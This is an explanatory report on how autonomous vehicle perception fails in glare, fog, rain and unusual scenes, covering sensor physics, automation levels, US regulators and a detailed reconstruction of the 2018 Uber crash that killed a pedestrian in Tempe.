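# Autonomous vehicle perception failures under glare, weather and unusual scenes

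## How driving systems perceive the road and how perception can fail

An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, uses sensors and computers to do the work of a human driver. Many ordinary cars now have driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. Both rely on perception, the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including what objects are present, how they are moving and where the road is clear. Vehicles using these systems have had crashes, some of them fatal, and have stopped or acted wrongly in sun glare, fog, rain, dust and floods, and in front of objects or situations that their software did not recognise.

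### From sensor data to braking

Suppose a car has broken down in the lane ahead, on a road where traffic moves at 65 miles per hour. A camera on an approaching vehicle captures the car's colour, outline and hazard lights, but the image is flat, so software has to work out the distance. Lidar measures distance directly by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. The echo from a car 100 metres away arrives after about two thirds of a microsecond. Thousands of echoes make up a point cloud, a three-dimensional outline of the scene. Radar times radio waves in the same way, and also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding.

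The *Vehicle Automation Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how an Uber test vehicle used lidar, radar and cameras. The vehicle fatally struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. It had one roof lidar with a range of just over 100 metres, eight radars that reached 180 metres in a narrow beam or 65 metres in a wide one, and ten cameras. The cameras had no fixed range, because the distance at which a camera picks up an object depends on the object's size and on visibility.

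The software in that system first detected an object, then tracked it over time to get its heading and speed, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It used the class to predict what the object would do. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. From this goal and the object's earlier positions, the software generated several possible paths. If one of them crossed the test vehicle's own path, the system changed its plan or began to avoid the hazard. For the broken-down car, the earlier positions matter most, because repeated measurements at the same spot are the evidence that it will not move with the traffic.

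An early mistake carries through all later steps, and there is little time to correct it. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers 29 metres every second. It needs about 60 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the maximum Uber's system allowed. If the sensors detect the broken-down car at 100 metres, the system has 40 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to complete every step between detection and braking. If fog cuts the detection distance to 50 metres, the car will hit it at about 27 miles per hour even if it brakes instantly.

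Newer systems do not always have such distinct steps. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) recounts how the industry began with separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since merged such modules into fewer, larger models. A pure "end-to-end" design goes further and uses one neural network to turn pixels into steering commands. Waymo argues that engineers can hardly tell how such a network reached a decision, so the company runs separate software that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law.

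### Several sensors or cameras alone

Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar because they complement each other and back each other up. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar supplies exact geometry, and radar measures velocity and works through much of the rain, fog and dust that obscures a camera's view. When something limits a camera's view, Waymo relies on lidar and radar to maintain perception (Waymo, 2026). It also uses detailed maps, which help when visibility is poor. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, also favours lidar, saying that where a camera is "completely blinded", lidar will show exactly what is in front of the car (Fortune, 2025). That is truer of glare than of fog, which also scatters laser light.

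Tesla uses only cameras for both its driver assistance and its Robotaxi service. According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, the company broke with a consensus of nearly two decades because it reasoned that people drive with eyes and a brain, so a car with cameras and enough computing power should manage too. Cost also played a part. In 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar sensors expensive and unnecessary (Fortune, 2025). He has also argued that extra sensors make a car less safe, asking in a post quoted by Futurism, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?"

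Sensors can disagree, and Uber's software needed a ranking that favored some tracking methods over others. Removing a sensor ends the disagreement but also discards whatever that sensor would have contributed, so whether removal helps depends on how often the cameras are wrong when the sensors disagree. Waymo regards its 200 million miles as proof that cameras are not enough, but those miles show only how its combination of sensors performs, not how cameras alone would have done on the same roads. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Fortune that its system can't be compared statistically with another because there are no comparable safety metrics. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, a decision that US regulators have since questioned.

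### Who is driving, where, and what happens when the system cannot go on

The same perception failure has different consequences depending on whether a human is supposed to be watching. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from an engineering standards body, defines levels of automation by the role that the human and the system each play. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), sets them out in its standard ISO 21448 roughly like this:

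| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A user ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

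The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. "Driver assistance" here means Level 2, where the system steers and controls speed but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has an automated driving system, built to do the whole driving task within stated limits. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is driver assistance despite its name, and Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns owners that it does not make the car autonomous. Waymo's taxis are Level 4. Uber's test vehicle had an automated driving system under development, supervised by a human operator on board.

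A system's stated limits are called its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light in which its developer designed it to operate. Uber's domain covered speeds up to 45 miles per hour on urban and rural roads but not highways, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. Software prevented the system from engaging off its mapped routes, but the operator was responsible for keeping it out of bad weather. Tesla's weather limits are even looser. Tesla warns in its manual that direct sun, fog, rain and snow "can significantly degrade performance", but leaves the driver to judge when conditions are too bad.

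Degradation detection is software meant to detect when the sensors' view is too poor, and then warn the driver or restrict the system. The simplest case is a blocked lens. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* concerns a recall in which a software update enabled cars to detect a blocked camera in the pillar behind the front door. Thin fog is harder to detect than a smear, which stays in the same place on the lens while the scene moves past it, because fog can produce a plausible picture of a road with the distant cars missing. Setting the detection threshold involves a trade-off between braking or handing over control unnecessarily and responding too late. In July 2026, US regulators used NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) to ask Tesla for counts of both kinds of error.

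Fallback is what happens when the system cannot continue. In driver assistance, the human takes over. At Level 3, the system asks a human to resume driving, for instance when a snowstorm begins (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, *Levels of Automation*). At Level 4, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, often a stop at the roadside. A stopped taxi can be a nuisance or a hazard, which is one reason Waymo (2025) heats and cleans its sensors so that its cars can keep driving in bad weather. In every case, something has to trigger the fallback. If the software does not detect that fog has degraded its cameras, it gives no warning and does not begin a stop, and safety in a Level 2 car then depends on a driver who has not been alerted.

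### Four kinds of failure

The crashes and tests in later sections involve four kinds of failure. Each has an invented example here:

- Lost signal: low sun saturates the camera, and the part of the image where the broken-down car should be is plain white.
- Misreading: a trailer carrying a boat shows up sharply in every image, and the software classifies it as roadside scenery.
- Unnoticed degradation: fog halves the distance at which the cameras can pick out a car, but the system holds its speed and the driver gets no warning.
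- Wrong response: the system correctly identifies a stopped car, predicts that it is about to pull away, and brakes too late.

This section includes the last of these because it looks like a perception failure from the outside, though strictly it isn't one, since the system identified the objects and their positions correctly. A single crash can also involve several kinds of failure, as when glare hides a car and the system doesn't detect the glare.

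Lost signals, misreadings and planning errors need to be told apart because their remedies differ. A second type of sensor may restore a lost signal, but it does little for a planner that brakes too late. More varied training data may correct a misreading. A certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee about a model's output, might also do so if it covered the relevant change in the image. Public records do not always show which failure occurred. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which the system "lost track of or never detected" the vehicle ahead, which could describe either a lost signal or a misreading.

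### Performance limits and broken parts

Nothing has broken in any of the four examples. Car makers had long worked with ISO 26262, a standard for malfunctions such as a failed chip or a software bug. It assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as intended. That may not be true of a system that has to interpret its surroundings, so ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It defines "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These may be in the specification, as when nobody provided for an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short.

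An insufficiency can be present in a car for years without causing harm. It is activated by a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario that sets off the system's hazardous reaction. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard on a highway. The circumstances that led to the mistake are the triggering condition, and the inaccurate classifier is the insufficiency. In the case of the broken-down car, the low sun is the triggering condition, the camera's limited ability to handle bright light is the insufficiency, and driving on without braking is the hazardous behaviour. If a loose cable had caused the white image, ISO 26262 would apply instead. ISO concedes that one could describe an insufficiency as a kind of systematic fault, so the distinction depends partly on which engineering methods suit the problem.

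The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, including a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free Level 2 system is steering, so a manufacturer who follows it cannot assume a perfectly attentive driver. It does not cover cyberattacks or set a universal figure for acceptable risk. Its sample criterion is one accident per "X km", where X comes from traffic statistics. A revision is at an early stage, and the working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026) entered study in July 2026.

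### What NHTSA and the NTSB can compel

Much of the public evidence on these failures comes from two US agencies with different powers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety. It does not approve cars before sale, but it investigates possible defects across whole fleets and oversees recalls. After an initial screening, it may open a preliminary evaluation, followed by an engineering analysis if the evaluation raises enough concern. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 months for an engineering analysis, but the preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD took 17 months. NHTSA's Standing General Order also requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, and those reports prompted the Tesla investigation.

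NHTSA can compel manufacturers to answer its questions. Its July 2026 letter to Tesla cites penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations, and a possible court injunction. A manufacturer whose product poses an unreasonable safety risk must file a recall and fix the problem for free, and NHTSA applies this rule to both software and mechanical parts. Most recalls are formally voluntary, but the agency can order one.

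The NTSB investigates individual crashes in depth. It can subpoena witnesses and evidence, and it publishes its findings on the probable cause and its safety recommendations. It cannot order a recall, fine a manufacturer or take a system off the road, and companies may decline to follow its recommendations. The NTSB also works with the companies it investigates. Its vehicle automation group for the Tempe crash included one representative from Uber and one from Volvo, the car's manufacturer. Uber also supplied the data investigators used to reconstruct, second by second, how its software had classified the pedestrian.

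## What glare, fog, rain and dust do to cameras, lidar and radar

Fog, rain and dust weaken the light that reaches a camera and the echoes that return to lidar and radar, and they often add false signals. The effect depends largely on the size of the particles relative to the wavelength, so fog that hides a car from a camera barely affects radar. Sun glare, by contrast, degrades the image mostly inside the camera.

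### Cameras in fog and dust

Fog droplets deflect some of the light travelling from a distant car to the camera. They also scatter daylight into the lens, which lays a pale veil over the image. The standard model of a foggy image adds the two effects together for each pixel:

I' = I·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Here, I is the pixel's brightness in clear air, and I' is its brightness in fog. d is the distance in metres from the camera to the object. A is the airlight, the brightness of fog so thick that nothing shows through it. t is the transmission, the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and β is the attenuation coefficient, a measure of how dense the fog is. In a colour image, the equation applies separately to red, green and blue.

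Visibility is the distance V at which contrast drops to 5 percent of its original value, so t is 0.05 when d equals V. *Pixel-Accurate Depth Evaluation in Realistic Driving Scenarios* (2019) gives the resulting relation as V = −ln(0.05)/β. This means β ≈ 3/V, or about 0.03 per metre at a visibility of 100 metres. In that fog, a car keeps 22 percent of its contrast at 50 metres and 5 percent at 100 metres. Researchers also use the model in reverse, to add fog to clear images. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, supplies each camera frame at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres.

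The fraction of light that reaches the camera directly from an object (t) falls exponentially with distance, so the road just ahead can look almost normal when everything beyond it has faded. Software can increase the remaining contrast, but this also amplifies image noise.

The model works best for uniform fog in daylight. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fog-FWL* that real fog is patchy. A single β may therefore be wrong for part of the image. At night the airlight comes from headlights and street lamps and varies across the scene. Ritter (2025) includes a fog scene in *Challenges of Automotive Perception Under Adverse Visibility Conditions for Automatic Driving Systems* in which pedestrians are invisible to a stereo camera because they stand next to a blinding headlight. Dust fits the same equation with a browner A, although a dust cloud behind a truck is usually even less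 uniform than fog.

### Sun glare

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest values that a scene contains or a camera can record. It can reach 100,000,000:1 in a real scene, compared with 256:1 in an ordinary 8-bit image, according to *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026). A camera pixel collects electrons as light falls on it. Once the pixel is full, or saturated, more light doesn't raise the value it records. If a white van and the low sun behind it both saturate the pixels, the camera records the same value for each.

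Exposure determines which part of a scene's brightness range a camera can capture. A short exposure preserves detail in a bright sky but loses a dark car in noise, while a long exposure shows the car but washes out the sky. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) used simulated images to compare exposure settings. On average, cars were about as easy to detect with the best single exposure as with bracketing, which combines several exposures. Bracketing should still help in some high-contrast scenes, probably including those with low sun over the road.

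Many high-dynamic-range cameras rely on multiple captures, which take time while the scene is moving. *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Contreras, Monroy and Bacca, 2025) proposes a pixel that resets to zero when full and keeps counting. Software then works out how many times each pixel reset. In their experiments, a detector performed about as well on these images as on conventional high-dynamic-range ones, and much better than on saturated images.

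Saturation affects the area around the sun, but stray light can spoil the rest of the picture. Ideally, a point of light in focus would reach only one pixel. In practice, light scatters off the lens surfaces and the inside of the camera body and spreads across the sensor. Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, model this with a glare spread function:

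g(r) = p₁δ(r) + p₂exp(−p₃r^p₄)

Here r is the distance in pixels from the light source. The first term is the light that lands in the right place (δ is zero everywhere except at the source), and the second is a halo that fades with distance. The four p values come from photographs of a small light taken with the cameras in question. Since the sun in one corner can affect a pixel in the opposite corner, the function has to cover an area twice as wide and twice as tall as the image. Vehicle cameras are especially prone to this because cost and size limits favour simple lenses without anti-glare coatings. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (2025) illustrates how this veiling glare lowers contrast and shifts colours across the whole image. The glare can therefore hide a car that is some way from the sun in the image.

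Software might do better with the sensor's raw values. Normally, a processor in the camera converts these into a picture designed for human eyes. It applies gamma encoding, which compresses the bright tones, and usually stores fewer brightness levels. Raw values are proportional to the light received and keep finer distinctions, so software can bring out a car in deep shadow or subtract an estimate of the stray light.

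Subtracting glare has a limit, however, because light arrives in random amounts. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, its count varies by about √N. Suppose glare adds 10,000 electrons to every pixel, while a dark car contributes 100 and the road beside it 200. Software can subtract the 10,000, but the remaining random variation is about 100 electrons, as large as the difference between the car and the road. Averaging over many pixels reduces this variation, but it helps less with a distant car, which covers only a few pixels.

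Saturated pixels are a harder limit because their raw values are at the maximum too, not just their processed ones. Alam and colleagues estimate the true brightness of saturated areas from the stray light they cast on dark parts of the image. This lets them remove more of the halo and improve detection around it. The method cannot reveal a pedestrian inside the white area, and it works only if the image has enough dark regions and the model fits the camera.

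*ILLRAW* (2026) reports clear benefits from raw images in high-contrast and low-light scenes, but the measured gains can be small. *SimROD* (2025) used mean average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false detections. The best raw-image method scored 26.7 on a low-light dataset, against 25.6 for processed images, and 69.7 against 70.3 on another dataset. Neither comparison isolates low sun. The physical limits also apply to what Tesla calls "direct photon counting".

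### Rain, spray and wet roads

Falling rain softens edges and lowers contrast in camera images, but it is often a camera's smallest problem in wet weather because there is a lot of empty air between the drops. According to *A Methodology to Model the Rain and Fog Effect*, a cubic metre of fog contains about a thousand times as many droplets as a cubic metre of rain. Dense fog therefore weakens a lidar signal more than heavy rain does.

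Water on the lens can do much more damage. Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, tested a camera on the outside of a research car. A small neural network detected a pedestrian in 100 percent of frames in dry conditions and 8.3 percent in rain. An air jet across the lens raised the rate in rain to 41.6 percent. This was one brief test with an old, lightweight detector, so the figures are a poor guide to how a production car would perform. But the jet could not clear the rain between the camera and the pedestrian, so drops on the lens must have caused a good part of the loss.

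Other vehicles can throw up spray on any wet road. In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*, Walz, Bijelic and colleagues (2021) estimate that wet roads occur about 100 times a year in northern America and Europe, compared with 12 times for dense fog. They fitted a car with water nozzles and parked it 10 metres in front of a test vehicle, whose camera looked out through the windscreen. In clear daylight, the camera's detector had an average precision of 100 percent. In spray, this fell almost to zero with the wipers off and recovered to 70.9 percent with them on. At night in spray, it reached only 29.4 percent with the wipers on, and 3.6 percent if the car ahead also had its brake lights on, because the spray scattered the red light.

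The team then had the spray vehicle overtake at 70 km/h and cut in front of the test vehicle, which was travelling at 60 km/h. A person looking at the images judged that spray blocked the camera's view for three to four seconds. When the overtaking vehicle was 20 km/h faster, the blockage lasted about one second. Detection improved as soon as the test vehicle was clear of the plume, even though there was still spray in the air behind the other car. Walz and colleagues conclude that water on the windscreen matters more than water in the air.

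A wet road can also reflect sunlight into a camera. *SemanticSpray++* (2024) includes images taken 20 to 30 metres behind another vehicle in which this reflection overexposes part of the picture and hides the vehicle. For lidar, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists missing ground returns as a fault, which occurs when a layer of water on asphalt absorbs laser energy.

### Lidar in fog, dust and exhaust

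A lidar pulse passes through the fog twice, so an object at distance R returns exp(−2βR) of its clear-air echo. At a visibility of 100 metres, a car 50 metres away returns 5 percent of its clear-air echo, and a car 100 metres away returns 0.25 percent. These figures are not directly comparable with the camera's 22 and 5 percent, because a camera needs contrast, whereas lidar needs an echo that stands out from noise and other echoes.

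Those other echoes come from fog droplets close to the sensor, which reflect part of each pulse (backscatter) and produce a cloud of false points around the vehicle. Dust does the same and can hide an obstacle behind it, and exhaust gases in cold weather also disturb laser scans, according to earlier studies cited in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019). In the spray tests, false points stretched 13.5 metres behind a car at 60 km/h and 22 metres at 100 km/h, and the lidar's detector reported nonexistent objects within the spray.

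A lidar's point count is a poor guide to whether it is working properly. Walz and colleagues used one lidar whose whole housing spins and throws off water, and its average count rose from 4,993 in clear conditions to 5,480 in fine spray because the spray added echoes. A second lidar had no way to clean itself, and a film of water cut its count from 2,015 to 128.

Backscatter can also keep a lidar from recording real echoes, because most lidars record only the two or three strongest peaks in each returning signal. Ikeda and colleagues recorded the whole signal while a fog machine blew fog between their sensor and parked cars 10 to 20 metres away. In the densest fog, the echo from a solid surface was the strongest peak for 11.6 percent of the laser rays aimed at the cars, and among the three strongest for 34.9 percent. Some of the missing echoes may be recoverable from the full signal, but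 Ikeda and colleagues have not yet reported how well any method recovers them.

In tests first presented in 2018, which became a reference point for later work, Bijelic and colleagues put four lidars in a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France. They moved a half-metre square target that reflected 90 percent of the light hitting it away from the lidars until the sensors could no longer detect it. When visibility was below 40 metres, no sensor could detect the target beyond 25 metres, although two of the lidars have a clear-weather range of up to 120 metres for highly reflective objects. The fog result is an upper bound, because the target was wet and faced the sensors directly, which can strengthen the echo. More laser power extended the range, but eye-safety rules limit that power.

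Some lidar developers have moved from the common 905-nanometre wavelength to 1,550 nanometres, where eye-safety rules allow stronger pulses. Dense fog is not much more transparent at the longer wavelength. A laboratory study cited by Bijelic and colleagues found that when visibility was under 500 metres, fog weakened light equally at all wavelengths between 600 and 1,500 nanometres.

Tests in a 200-metre Japanese weather chamber in December 2024 suggest that the problem remains. Ritter, who co-wrote the 2018 study and took part in the tests, reports that conventional sensors "still degrade strongly" in bad weather. In one of his fog scenes, neither lidar nor an ordinary camera can pick out pedestrians about 30 metres away. A thermal camera can, and so can a gated camera, which sends out a flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. This timing blocks most of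 the light scattered back by nearby fog. Ritter worked on the project that developed the gated camera, so his view that it is the best solution needs independent support.

*Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) measured the range at which a whole detection system works, which matters more for driving than whether a single echo returns. A test car drove towards a stationary car in heavy fog on a closed track in South Korea. Its lidar software first detected the stationary car at 27 to 47 metres. Sometimes the software missed the car altogether or reported a patch of fog as an object, and its confidence scores did not indicate a problem.

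### Why radar copes better, and where it is weak

Automotive radar works at about 77 gigahertz, with a wavelength of 4 millimetres. Fog droplets measure 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, so the waves pass them with almost no loss. *FogDrive* therefore leaves its radar data unaltered, arguing that simulated radar fog would introduce a fault that does not occur in reality. *Pointillism* (2022) used a fog generator in front of a vehicle and found that the fog severely affected lidar and camera but not radar.

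Rain affects radar more, because large drops are about as big as its wavelength. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) puts the loss in heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour at about 10 decibels per kilometre for radar and 35 for a 905-nanometre lidar. A signal reflected off a car 100 metres away travels 200 metres, so this rain leaves about 63 percent of the radar echo and 20 percent of the lidar echo. Raindrops can also produce false echoes, and moisture on the radar's cover can distort the signal.

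Radar's main weakness is its blurred picture. It can measure distance to within a few centimetres but is much worse at telling which direction an echo came from. The radar used by Walz and colleagues had an angular resolution of 1 degree in its long-range beam, or 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, compared with 0.02 degrees, or 3.5 centimetres, for their camera. A pedestrian beside a parked van may therefore merge with it in the radar image. *A Hybrid mmWave and Camera System for Long-Range Depth Imaging* (2021) notes that vertical resolution tends to be worse still because car makers have not considered it very important. Reflections off barriers and buildings can also add "ghost" targets where there is nothing.

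Poor vertical resolution makes stationary objects particularly difficult for radar. Its speed measurements cannot tell them apart, because from a moving car every stationary object approaches at the car's own speed, whether it is a bridge, an overhead sign, a manhole cover or a broken-down car. A system that braked for all of them would be unusable, so many driver assistance systems ignore or give less weight to echoes from objects they have never detected moving. In fog, the software may therefore discard a good radar echo from a broken-down car.

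Newer "4D" radar measures height as well as distance, direction and speed, which should make this filtering less necessary. *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) reviews systems that combine it with cameras or lidar to make up for what those sensors lose in fog and smoke.

### Stopping distance in fog

How much of this matters on the road depends on speed. At 65 miles per hour (about 105 km/h), a car travels about 44 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and another 60 while braking at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs about 104 metres to stop. United Nations rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, as listed by Ritter, require similar forward detection ranges of 90 metres at 100 km/h and 110 metres at 110 km/h.

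A camera's detection range in fog depends on how much contrast its detector needs. Visibility is defined by a contrast threshold of 5 percent, which is optimistic for a detector that must also identify the object. The table compares this with an illustrative threshold of 20 percent, for a dark car against a bright background and a driver or system that reacts 1.5 seconds after the car becomes detectable.

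| Visibility | β (per metre) | Contrast left at 104 m | Range and outcome at 5% threshold | Range and outcome at 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.015 | 21% | 200 m; stops | 107 m; stops with 3 m to spare |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 4% | 100 m; hits at 17 mph | 54 m; hits at 59 mph |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 0.2% | 50 m; hits at 61 mph | 27 m; hits at 65 mph |

The car needs 104 metres to stop. When visibility is 100 metres, at the higher threshold, it has barely begun to brake when it hits the obstacle. Even a system that reacted instantly would need 60 metres to brake, more than the 54 available. Lidar does not necessarily solve the problem. Lee measured detection distances of 27 to 47 metres in heavier fog, and a car with the same reaction time and brakes could stop within those distances only from about 26 to 38 miles per hour.

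Slowing down would solve much of the problem if the vehicle could tell how far its sensors reach. Ritter says that no simple method of estimating visibility works well enough, and that by the time fog shows up as clutter in the lidar data, it is too late to switch the system off. Lee proposes using that clutter to measure visibility. The echo from fog fades with distance at a rate that depends on β, so software can fit a line to the echo data and calculate visibility. Lee's formula uses 3.912 where the 5 percent definition of visibility requires 3.0, so its distances are about 30 percent longer. In Lee's two main recordings, β was 0.21 to 0.22 per metre, which means a visibility of about 14 metres by the 5 percent definition. The method remains untested in much thinner fog, with visibility of 100 or 200 metres, where a car might still be travelling at 65 miles per hour.

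## Crash investigation: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving an automated vehicle. Bad weather played no part, and the road was dry and lit by street lamps, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier, and the system logged no sensor fault during the trip. Radar and lidar both detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, but the software misinterpreted the data.

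The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route that Uber's fleet had already driven about 50,000 times. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator supervising the automated driving system, sat alone in the driver's seat.

Herzberg was crossing from the median, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Signs there prohibited crossing, although the median had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway. Blood tests found methamphetamine at a level that the NTSB considers a strong sign of impairment.

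### The recorded timeline

In the NTSB's reconstruction of the last seconds, "other" is the software's label for an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar first detects Herzberg and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static | Lidar detects her; the software treats her as a new object |
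| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | Label changes; no tracking history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Label stays the same, so the software can use her last positions |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | Each change of label discards the history |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | Label changes; no tracking history |
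| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Label stays the same |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | The system plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her is no longer possible; the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
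| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Vasquez turns the wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0 | 39 | – | – | Impact |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before then, but mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The system's plan did not account for Herzberg until 1.5 seconds before impact.

### Why the changing labels mattered

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed. The software then treated Herzberg as a new object with only one known position, which isn't enough to calculate direction or speed, and predicted that she would stay where she was.

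Even when a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the prediction was wrong, because it also depended on the goal assigned to the label. The software expected a bicycle, like a vehicle, to continue along its lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as static, so they counted as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. It assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from the person's observed movement, and only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, a label it never gave Herzberg.

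The discarded positions were enough to predict the collision, even without a label for Herzberg. She was about 3 metres from the edge of the median when radar first detected her. By 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, about 6 metres from the median based on the lane widths in the NTSB's report. She had moved roughly 3 metres sideways in 1.7 seconds. At that pace, she would reach the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact, and the lidar did detect her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds.

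The car also had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. By the same calculation, it could still have stopped in time if it had begun braking at 2.5 seconds, when the software predicted that a bicycle would ride along the next lane.

The NTSB gives two accounts of why the software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. One attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* likewise describes a system that could recognise pedestrians only near crosswalks. Elsewhere, the NTSB writes that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of crossing mid-block. The second account is more plausible, because a rule for predicting a pedestrian's path away from a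 crosswalk would have had no use if the system could not recognise pedestrians there. However, it does not explain why the classifier failed to recognise Herzberg. The bicycle may have caused the failure, but the NTSB does not identify a cause.

Uber's software did not properly provide for jaywalkers, even though the company had reason to expect people to cross there. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them while testing.

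### One second without braking

The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then followed Uber's procedure for emergencies, which the company defined as situations that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a jerk (the rate at which braking changes) above 5 metres per second cubed. Under these limits, the brakes needed up to 1.4 seconds to build to the maximum.

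In the first step, "action suppression", the system held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The system did not alert Vasquez when this second began, contrary to IEEE Spectrum's account. Her only warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

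After that second, if braking within the limits could still prevent the crash, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If not, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, on the assumption that the operator would step in. Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of a little over 8 metres per second squared, which is above Uber's limit but below the 9 that police found the car could achieve on that road. Brakes need time to build up force, so the car would probably not have stopped completely even if it had started braking at that moment.

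If the system had started braking immediately within its existing limits, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These approximate figures suggest that removing the one-second delay would have done little without faster braking. The software had already lost more time relabelling her than it lost to the delay.

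### The Volvo system that Uber switched off

The XC90 had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, called City Safety, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. City Safety switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

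Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 versions of the crash, varying Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle and assuming that the driver did nothing. In the simulation, the system detected Herzberg at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could avoid her without stopping because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

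The simulation probably overstates how well City Safety would have performed. Volvo tested its own product, assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and modeled Herzberg as walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The NTSB also gives 43 mph as the top speed at which the pedestrian function could avoid or soften a collision. The car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated warning sounded, and the NTSB does not explain the difference.

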